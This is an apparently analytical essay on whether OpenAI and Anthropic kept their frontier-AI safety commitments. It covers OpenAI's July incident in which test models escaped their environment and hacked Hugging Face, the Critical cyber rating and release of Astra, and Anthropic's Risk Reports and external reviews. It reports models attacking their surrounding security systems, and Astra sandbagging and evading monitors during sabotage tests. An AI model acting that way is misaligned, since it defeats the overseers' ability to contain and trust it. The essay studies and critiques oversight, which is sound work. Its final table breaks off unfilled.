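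The second route fits the July attack better, since it doesn't mention severity or require many targets. But whether the attack qualifies depends on what OpenAI had told the models to do. A model that received only a broad goal and chose to attack another company would come much closer to Critical than one that received detailed instructions. By 18 August, as Forlini noted, OpenAI still had not told the public what it had asked the models to do.

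OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report after a review with external advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. On 7 August, OpenAI confirmed that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On 1 September, it called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical, which implies that it had not given the unnamed model that rating. OpenAI did not say whether it had found the unnamed model to be below the threshold or had never made a determination.

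The second possibility would not necessarily have broken the rules. OpenAI requires a Capabilities Report before a covered deployment, and it tests a model earlier in development only if its own forecasts justify it. The Safety Advisory Group also decides when to order a deeper investigation of a model that may be close to Critical. An unreleased model could therefore hack another company before anyone at OpenAI had to decide what level it had reached.

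However, OpenAI's duty to protect Critical models is worded to apply when a model "reaches" the threshold, not when OpenAI determines that it has. On that wording, OpenAI may have broken its promise in July even if nobody had assessed the unnamed model. If the model was Critical, OpenAI had to have safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm during development, and its safeguards did not keep the model inside its test environment. OpenAI could reply that the harm was far below its definition of severe, but the promise covers the risk of severe harm, whether or not such harm occurs.

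To settle the question, an outsider would have needed the unnamed model, its instructions and the records of what it did, all of which OpenAI held. OpenAI has since deactivated the model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). Deactivating a dangerous model is a sensible precaution and goes further than the framework requires, but it also makes an outside test less likely. Outsiders also could not be sure who was doing the assessing, because the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

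OpenAI may have broken its own requirements even if GPT-5.6 Sol was not Critical. The model was High, and at that level OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. Critics had cited the same requirement over GPT-5.3-Codex. On 18 August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Forlini reported that OpenAI learned of the hack only a week after it happened. OpenAI could still argue that running a model through a test is not "deployment", so the requirement did not apply.

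### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI paused some work because of the Hugging Face incident and other work because of its findings about Astra, which it says was not involved in the incident. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It gave more detail on 18 August and 1 September.

| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
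| Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Stopped them immediately after the incident, then restored them case by case |
| Reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release | Paused for two weeks after the incident |
| Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | Paused from 7 August, with "a significant number" of workloads still waiting on 18 August |
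| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August, and apparently the large run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Smaller-scale training, other research and customer products | Continued |

The best-known figure, the two-week pause, therefore relates to the Hugging Face incident. The finding about Astra led OpenAI to pause only the work that did not meet the new requirements.

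This was much less than halting all development of Astra, but it is hard to show that OpenAI had promised more. Until 1 September, it had said only that it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI requires a halt for models that have reached Critical and additional safeguards for models it forecasts will reach it. It was adding those safeguards. On this reading, OpenAI did more in August than it had promised.

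When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier. By OpenAI's own account, then, Astra was never officially Critical without sufficient safeguards, so the promise to halt never took effect for the first model it could have applied to.

The sequence may have an innocent explanation. OpenAI says it gathered more evidence during August, and careful testing takes weeks. In the browser test described below, a single attack took Astra more than a day. But a developer that wanted to avoid a halt could produce the same published dates by working on its safeguards first and leaving the determination until last.

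OpenAI also sets the terms for ending the halt. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate standards, and OpenAI did not promise to publish them or have anyone else approve them. On 7 August, OpenAI listed measures such as isolated test environments, restricted network access, better protection of the model's weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. If that list was the specification, OpenAI could continue any work that complied with it. A stricter reader would expect the framework itself to include a Critical standard, alongside the appendix that describes the High standard, but OpenAI has not published a Critical standard.

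### Did the rating cost OpenAI anything?

OpenAI could have made a case for giving Astra a lower rating, but it didn't. This is the best counterexample so far to what critics of judgment-based commitments expect, which is that a developer will resolve doubts in favour of release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains several results that a reluctant company could have explained away. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. But OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two zero-day flaws in the process.

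OpenAI's staff then set Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas or steer its research. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the staff later found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, and it succeeded 12 hours later. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

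The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-day flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that its success rate on the challenges rated Hard was 39%, up from 17% for Sol. But neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category, Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

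Both routes to a Critical rating include the word "hardened". OpenAI could have cited Irregular's finding, argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems, and rated Astra High rather than Critical. Few outsiders could have called that unreasonable. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had treated a lack of proof as a reason not to apply safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex.

The rating had practical consequences. Axios, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers full access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, and it warned that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It is unclear how much of the delay came from the rating. A spokesperson told Forlini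 that the release was delayed by "a certain number of weeks", partly because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and partly because OpenAI took extra time over safety.

The timing also makes Astra a weaker test of how OpenAI uses its discretion. OpenAI made the determination within weeks of a public scandal, when a second escape by a model rated too low would have been disastrous for the company. A high rating also had some commercial value. Forlini reported that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, and customers who want to find flaws in their own systems have reason to want the model that finds the most. This value seems unlikely to have outweighed weeks of delay to a flagship product, but it would have offset some of the loss.

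Astra is therefore a counterexample to the claim that discretion always favours release. It is weaker evidence against the claim that developers tend to favour release without outside scrutiny. The unnamed July model would be more useful for testing that second claim, because its rating would have shown what OpenAI concluded before the scandal.

### Why OpenAI released a Critical model

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after designating it as Critical. Version 2 permits this if the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the same standard a High model must meet.

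OpenAI's case addressed the danger that malicious people would use Astra to attack well-defended systems and the danger that Astra would do something similar unprompted. For misuse, it cited a test in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also added user monitoring and a stricter boundary for accounts it considered risky. OpenAI announced no pass mark for the test, so readers can see that Astra did better than Sol but not whether 91.5% was enough. The test also covers only the model's own refusals, and other safeguards are supposed to catch some of the remaining 8.5%.

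To assess the danger from Astra itself, OpenAI built a test based on the July incident, in which it gave models very difficult hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also began monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions whenever customers used it with tools, and could stop a task automatically.

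OpenAI acknowledged that this plan had a weakness, because Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI responded that Astra was less inclined to misbehave. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that the absence of observed failures did not establish that Astra was reliable in every setting.

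The full argument is in an internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI says informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI says the public summary leaves out details that could help attackers. Some of that secrecy is justified, but it leaves outsiders with a list of improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol, while the standard concerns how much risk remains. A model can behave much more safely than its predecessor and still pose more risk because it is much more capable.

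### The British government's test

In December, the AI Security Institute, an outside body within the British government, published evidence on the rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network, which the institute calls its hardest such simulation. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute wrote that the results highlighted a rapid advance in cyber capability since April.

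The test is mainly relevant to the second route to Critical. Designers of earlier simulations often planted a weakness for the model to find. The institute explains in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Zero Energy had no planted weakness and that its designers had reviewed the network's security. The models therefore had to devise their own attack, which is a fair approximation of a "novel" strategy against a "hardened" target.

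The test is only an approximation. Thesis9 points out in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest in five hours and 18 minutes, but a real company might have noticed an intruder in that time. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. That was right for checking a capability rating, because OpenAI defines the threshold by what a model can do without safeguards, but the results don't show whether the public version's safeguards were sufficient.

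The institute's results were consistent with the rating OpenAI had already given Astra, and they came three months after the release. Nobody had accused OpenAI of rating Astra too high, so the test did not settle a dispute. The results would have mattered much more if OpenAI had rated Astra only High, because they would then have been strong evidence of a mistake.

The test helps with half of the July question. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that hacked Hugging Face, and its failure in Zero Energy supports OpenAI's decision to rate it High, although one failed simulation can't prove that a model is below the threshold. The institute reported no results for the unnamed model. With access in July, the institute might have produced similar evidence within weeks, even with the threshold's wording unchanged. The vague terms would still have left room for argument, but far less than there is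 now.

### Rewriting a threshold as models reach it

Astra reached Critical before OpenAI had updated its framework, though the company had expected to finish the update first. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI has not published a new version. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes how the company contains, tests and monitors models from training to release, but OpenAI did not present it as a replacement.

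OpenAI had said it expected to make this update but had not promised to, so missing it did not breach the framework. But if it had published a Critical standard in the spring of 2026, readers could have compared its safeguards for Astra with rules it wrote before it had a finished model to sell. Any standard it writes now will come after it has released two Critical models, and it will have an obvious reason to choose one that those releases already meet.

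There is still a good case for rewriting the framework. Version 2 deals mainly with deployment, but the July models caused damage during a test, and the text did not clearly require anyone to assess the unnamed model. OpenAI plans to extend the framework across training, which would tighten it. A change would be worrying if it moved the threshold itself, especially if OpenAI made the change when a model was about to cross it.

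OpenAI has loosened a limit before. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium risk". Version 2 removed the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no practical part in its work. Strong safeguards might have brought Astra within the old limit, because the old levels described risk, whereas the new ones describe capability. But anyone who relied on the earlier promise in 2024 would probably not have expected OpenAI to sell a model at its highest level of cyber capability to the general public two years later.

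Version 2 of the framework was in force in July and August, so a rewrite cannot change whether OpenAI complied then. For future models, though, OpenAI has little choice but to rewrite it, because Critical is the highest level. Now that Astra has reached that level and OpenAI considers its safeguards adequate, a more dangerous successor has no further cyber threshold to cross. OpenAI would have to halt development again only if it decided that its existing standards no longer sufficed. Until it adds another level or a firmer standard, the main limit on its next cyber model is its own judgment of whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

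## Does publishing the reasoning make a judgment checkable?

OpenAI's full argument for releasing Astra is in an internal Safeguards Report, so outsiders can assess only a summary. A developer could keep the decision for itself but publish the argument behind it. Anthropic does much of this in its Risk Reports, the first two of which it published in February and August 2026. Readers can dispute far more in them than in a bare "we determine". But the last step, deciding that the remaining risk is worth taking, is almost as hard to test as it would be without the published argument.

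### Safety cases

Engineers call this kind of document a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They might start with the claim that an oil platform can operate safely, then divide it into smaller claims until each one depends on something people can inspect, such as a test result or a maintenance record. A critic can then point to the claim that is wrong and work out which other claims depend on it.

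Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes the case, and a regulator has to accept it. But people can write a safety case without thinking hard about safety. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the engineers had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. The written case helped him show this, because many hazards in it were still marked as unresolved.

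Anthropic has drawn on safety case methods since 2024. It wrote a pilot report on one danger before it had to produce a full report. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would autonomously take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe.

The August 2026 report is closer to a full safety case. Anthropic divided its argument about misaligned models into eight main claims, some with several parts. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to reason or act harmfully without leaving traces. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did, as Mowshowitz points out on his blog thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A reader who doubts Claim 1 therefore knows how much of the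 argument depends on it.

But Mowshowitz found several of the supporting claims hard to evaluate from outside. One relies on Anthropic's experience of trying to train misaligned models, and another on details of how it trained the models in question. Readers can use a clear structure to see where evidence is needed, but they still depend on Anthropic to supply it.

### What a Risk Report must contain

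Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and include in it:

- **Threats and evidence:** how each kind of catastrophe could happen, what tests show about the models' abilities and behaviour, and how well the safeguards work.
- **Remaining risk:** how much risk is left after the safeguards, and whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the policy's thresholds.
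- **Risk-benefit determination:** whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks, and why.
- **Past decisions:** notable changes or lapses in safeguards since the last report, missed goals, and any decision between reports to start using a significantly riskier model inside the company. Anthropic must discuss whether such a decision still looks reasonable.

The review of past decisions may be the most useful part for critics. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in one report, it must either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy departures from it. Later readers can then compare Anthropic's conduct with the description, although Anthropic makes the comparison first.

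Anthropic's experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead. They send their decisions, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which therefore normally see the reasoning after the executives have approved it.

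If Anthropic defends a decision largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk competitors already create, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves. If Anthropic also considers the industry-wide risk high, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. But Anthropic does not specify who decides whether the argument about competitors played a "major role". In February, it judged that the risk would be low even if every developer had similar models and practices, so it did not need this argument. An executive who wanted to avoid a board vote would have a reason to reach the same conclusion.

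Anthropic can redact the public version to comply with the law, protect intellectual property, keep dangerous details from attackers or preserve privacy, among other reasons. Since July 2026, it has had to disclose that each redaction exists. It aims to justify each one briefly, but warns that the explanation will often be very general.

### From a score of 0.613 to "very low"

In the February report, Anthropic judged the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, would automate research, especially AI research, with catastrophic results. The model had scored just above a threshold Anthropic had set, so the determination depended mainly on staff opinion. Anthropic rated the risk "very low" and listed five pieces of evidence.

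| Evidence | Result | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public software test | The model solved 21.24 of 45 on average | Anyone with access to the model and the test can rerun it |
| Internal tests of improving machine-learning code and training small models | At or near the maximum on most tasks | The tests can no longer measure improvement, but the tasks are private |
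| Internal tests based on scaled-down research projects | 0.613, against a "rule-out" score of 0.6 | The score is above the line, but outsiders cannot tell whether 0.6 was a sensible line |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | None thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months | The report describes the question and the sample, but not each person's answers |
| Plots of how fast Anthropic's models were improving | Fairly steady progress, with "low confidence" | The plots are private |

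A score below 0.6 would have counted as evidence that the model could not match an entry-level researcher. The model scored 0.613, so the test no longer provided that evidence, but it did not show that the model could match one either. The 0.6 threshold was also less objective than it looks, because the designer of the tests had set it by judgment.

Anthropic based its determination primarily on the survey because most of its tests had stopped being informative, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A careful reader could find weaknesses in the survey without private information. Anthropic asked staff whether there was more than a 50% chance that the model could become a replacement with better software tools. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could have reported the same result. Anthropic also disclosed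 that it had included a wider range of staff than in earlier surveys, which focused on heavy users. That change may partly explain the newer, more modest estimates of the model's usefulness.

The system card for Opus 4.6 pointed to a more serious problem. Five of the 16 participants had at first given a different answer, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify what they meant. Yet Anthropic wrote in the Risk Report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR, which had access to private material, learned that one of the five had never directly said the model fell short, so the statement was inaccurate. A reader with only the public documents could have suspected the error but not confirmed it.

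Readers could also see a gap in the argument. Anthropic's threshold covered models that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" research, but most of the company's evidence concerned whether the model could replace people. A model might greatly accelerate research while humans still chose the direction. The most direct evidence on acceleration was the plots in which Anthropic had low confidence.

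The survey could even be cited against Anthropic's conclusion. The median participant thought the model had raised productivity by 100%. A model that doubled productivity would have crossed the threshold then in force, on one reading that Anthropic ruled out only in April. The survey would not have been strong evidence that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, because people are often bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. But it would have given critics a specific number to ask Anthropic about.

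None of this shows that the risk was higher than "very low", and METR agreed with the rating because of other evidence. Publishing the reasoning let readers find faults in the argument, but they would have needed more evidence to tell whether its conclusion was true.

### What Anthropic corrected in August

In the February report, Anthropic listed real-time filters among its protections against people using its models to make biological weapons. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors help train models by giving feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging.

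Anthropic disclosed the problem in its August report. It had used another model to search the transcripts for harmful biological content. All but 62 of the transcripts that the search rated high risk came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

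Readers of the February report could not have discovered this failure. But Anthropic had published a specific claim about its filters, so the failure made that claim wrong and Anthropic had to correct it. If it had written only that its safeguards were appropriate, it could have fixed the problem in April without contradicting anything it had said.

The disclosure may also be evidence of a breach. Version 3 of the policy took effect on 24 February and committed Anthropic to maintain its existing protections, including the filters, but the filters stayed off on these platforms until April. Anthropic could reply that those protections allow exemptions for trusted users. But it wrote that many of the outside companies that vetted the contractors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it considers. Critics would have a reasonable case that Anthropic broke a substantive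 commitment, and nearly all their evidence would come from Anthropic.

One rating in the August report also does not follow directly from the argument, and here judgment led Anthropic to be more cautious. The company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The Next Web reports that senior people at the company disagreed about the change.

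Readers could still check whether the argument was consistent. Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic's Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The total risk can't be lower than one of its parts, so by Anthropic's own claims the overall rating had to be "low" rather than "very low". He could see this without knowing anything about the company's models.

Redactions are a firmer limit on what readers can check. Anthropic asked its Mythos 5 model to review the draft with access to internal documents and messages, and published the criticisms. The review was hardly independent, since Mythos 5 was one of the models the report assessed. But one criticism was that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about alignment, when it could have published a more abstract account. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing,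 but they can't tell whether it would change their minds.

### Who decides when an outsider must look?

Anthropic could address this by letting someone outside the company see the full report. Its policy requires such access only when two conditions are met. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, which is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The public version must also be "significantly redacted", so that a reader could not meaningfully assess Anthropic's conclusions.

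The policy requires a review only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the capability threshold. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, it also avoids the review that might have caught the mistake. METR later thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had concluded otherwise, so the policy did not require a review of the August report.

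Anthropic has less control over the condition about redactions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide alone that a report is significantly redacted. Employees who see the full version can also object if the public one is misleading. They would probably find it easier to judge whether a redaction hides something important than whether a model can automate research.

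But the condition covers only what Anthropic removes from a report, not evidence that was never in it. METR noted that the February section on automated research relied substantially on private evidence, including the survey and the internal tests, although Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in that section. A company that included less evidence in its report would have less to redact, and so would be less likely to need a review.

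Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request a review in other cases, which narrows the gap. It also approves the reviewers. Its members are still part of Anthropic's governance, but they have less reason than the executives to protect a release date. The Trust had not requested such a review when Anthropic published the August report.

These arrangements reduce the problem. The company can avoid a review of a seriously misleading report only if the Trust also chooses not to ask for one. That is better than leaving the choice to the two officers who approved the report. But the automatic trigger still does nothing when the company overlooks or denies a dangerous capability.

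Anthropic has gone further than its policy requires. METR reviewed the February report, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) later assessed part of the August report, using the internal version. Anthropic has also begun working with evaluators based inside the company, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive, Amodei (2026).

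Anthropic declared in November that it had met the threshold, so its next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, could be the first that requires a review. But the review condition applies to a *model* that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic based its declaration partly on forecasts about future models. It could therefore argue that no model in the next report is "highly capable".

Another part of the policy suggests that an outside review should happen anyway. A table of what Anthropic will do at this threshold lists Risk Reports subject to review by at least one outside party, and does not mention redactions. But a footnote describes that column as an overview that adds no separate plans, which favours the narrower reading. Anthropic could settle the matter by commissioning the review.

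### GovAI's assessment

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI started out with a negative view of version 3, but their analysis was fairly favourable. They considered three options for a company that no longer expected to keep its promise to pause. It could pause anyway and fall behind its competitors. It could keep the promise but use an exception for cases where competitors had weaker safeguards, which would give it a reason to play down the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and disclose more. They preferred the last option, and thought the Risk Reports partly made up for what Anthropic had removed. They noted that no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

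GovAI also valued coverage of models that Anthropic uses only internally, since a model can be dangerous before its release. In August, this requirement led Anthropic to describe an unreleased model, which it called Model 2, as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Outsiders would otherwise have had little chance to ask whether Model 2 was safe.

GovAI's main worry about the reports was that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. GovAI wrote this before the Trust gained the power to request reviews, so the criticism is now somewhat too strong. But the Trust can only request a review, and the executives still decide whether the assessment is adequate.

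GovAI suggested some firmer promises that would place relatively little burden on Anthropic, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys any model above a certain capability level. An auditor could use the company's records to check whether it kept either promise.

A published argument may also have less effect than a pause. GovAI expected a pause to persuade people that the danger was serious, and doubted that a report admitting unacceptable risk while defending a release would do the same. It thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. So far, Anthropic has still been willing to hold back, pausing the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But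 no fixed promise required this pause, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do under more commercial pressure.

The August report supports GovAI's hope that Anthropic would be candid. Mowshowitz, one of the policy's harshest critics, wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of the reports, because Anthropic had revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose. The policy requires Anthropic to cover certain topics but gives it a lot of freedom over how much to reveal, so a less candid company could follow the same rules and publish much less.

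### What a critic could now disprove

Factual claims are the easiest part of a published argument to test. In April 2026, three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the Mythos Preview model, Anthropic corrected a description of its monitoring system to say that testers had attacked one key component, not the whole system. An untested part could contain a weakness that a model exploits. The original claim was specific enough that an employee or outside reviewer with the test records could have shown it was wrong.

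Readers can also compare a developer's statements over time. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August, Anthropic wrote that its models might give such attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, that statement would have come close to conceding that the models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic said the new wording better reflected the danger it was concerned about, and it may have had good reasons for the change, but critics can use the published record to show that the change affected the result.

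Comparisons are less useful when they involve only labels. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, changing the alignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low" to match the body. Seven weeks later, it rated misalignment risk "low" in the August report. Anyone could see the mismatch in the system card, but Anthropic had attached no probability to either label in February's summary of its ratings. Without a probability, or at least a definition, it is hard to say what evidence would make "very low" the wrong label.

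Plans are easier to check if the developer writes down what will count as success. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and said it would report how the findings compared. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal on 6 October. Because the company keeps the original wording online, readers can confirm that it did not lower the target. They can also see that the goal covered chemical and biological weapons, while the comparison used bounties on its biological filters. But Anthropic ran the comparison and declared the result, so readers have to trust its account of who found more.

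Regular measurements could also make determinations about automated research easier to check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. If Anthropic keeps publishing these figures on the same basis, readers could check a future claim that AI is not accelerating its research against the trend.

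The risk-benefit determination is much harder to disprove. In February, Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks were low and the company could do useful things, such as showing that safer practices are workable and informing the world about AI. A critic might reply that Anthropic's presence speeds up a dangerous race. To settle this, the critic and Anthropic would have to agree on how the industry would have developed without the company, and on how much benefit could justify a small chance of catastrophe. No test of Opus 4.6 could answer either question. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an explanation of the determination, but an explanation that convinced nobody would still comply.

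## What can outside reviewers establish after the fact?

In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a "very low" risk of automating research with catastrophic results, based on evidence that had emerged since the release. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do such work, and nobody had publicly reported it automating a key field. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's February report.

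A reviewer can ask whether the developer followed its procedure, whether its determination was reasonable given the evidence at the time, and whether the determination turned out to be correct. These questions can have different answers. If Anthropic drafted, approved and published its February report exactly as its policy requires, a reviewer who checked only the procedure would have found nothing wrong. METR found the report's argument inadequate, but events so far suggest that the conclusion was right.

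The most important question about a promise that begins "when we determine" is whether the judgment was reasonable, but reviewers also need the most access and expertise to answer it.

### Checking whether a company followed its framework

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) explain how an independent reviewer could check whether a company follows its own framework. They would have a separate "adequacy" review assess whether the framework is good enough to control the risks.

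Compliance reviews would probably change behaviour, partly because people work more carefully when they know an audit is coming. Employees also sometimes tell an outsider about problems they haven't told their managers. A good result could also reassure rivals, which is useful when companies such as OpenAI and Meta define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors release.

Reviews also cost money, take up senior staff's time, and can expose secrets. The paper cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation, or because a record that the company knew about a danger could hurt it in court. Reviewers who want to keep a large client have a reason to pass it.

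Judgment-based promises are also hard to review because almost any conduct can satisfy a vague commitment. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews of such commitments could become "mere box-ticking exercises". A reviewer can avoid this by reporting that the evidence does not settle whether the company complied. Homewood and colleagues also suggest requiring reviewers to list the commitments that need clearer definitions. If a company published that list, readers would know which promises even an insider with full access could not test.

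The paper compares six kinds of reviewer. The Big Four accounting firms know how to run a compliance review but know little about advanced AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know the models but had never carried out a compliance review when the paper appeared. The other candidates are consulting firms, AI auditors, security auditors and law firms. Homewood and colleagues combine the choice of reviewer with other choices to form three packages.

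| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation organisation | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Public documents, organisation charts, board minutes | Also internal reports, approval emails and staff interviews | Also day-to-day messages, system logs and live tests |
| Method | Grade the company against the framework's own words | Turn the framework into a short list of checks | Turn it into a full list of checks |
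| What outsiders learn | That a review took place | The overall result, with a private summary for key parties | A summary, with private details for key parties |
| If the company falls short | No delay | Delay some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A reviewer's findings depend largely on which evidence they examine. Anthropic's biological filters were off on its contractors' platforms for almost a year. A reviewer who read only board minutes would have had no reason to suspect this, but one who tested the live platforms might have discovered it by entering a request the filters should have blocked.

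The choice of method affects how much discretion the company keeps. Suppose a company promises to keep its safety case accurate after releasing a model. In the paper's example, the reviewer would look for five things, including two named staff who monitor the safety case and a quarterly review of threats. Anyone with the records can check those. But the company, or a firm it hires, writes the list, and the company could pass all five checks while the safety case goes out of date. The company would have moved some of its discretion from the determination to the checklist. This is still an improvement, because the company must write the checklist before the review and cannot adjust it to fit the result.

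Anthropic and G42 have committed to commission compliance reviews. Anthropic's roughly annual review covers only procedure. The reviewer could report that Anthropic had published a Risk Report late or failed to brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but would not have to consider whether a rating of "very low" was justified. Anthropic does not promise to publish the findings, and it does not appear to have published any by early December 2026. The public therefore knows more about what outsiders think of Anthropic's reasoning than about whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures.

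### What METR's reviews found

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's arguments. The earliest, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined a similar claim about Opus 4.6. Two later reviews covered automated research.

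| Subject and date | What METR saw | Main disagreement | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
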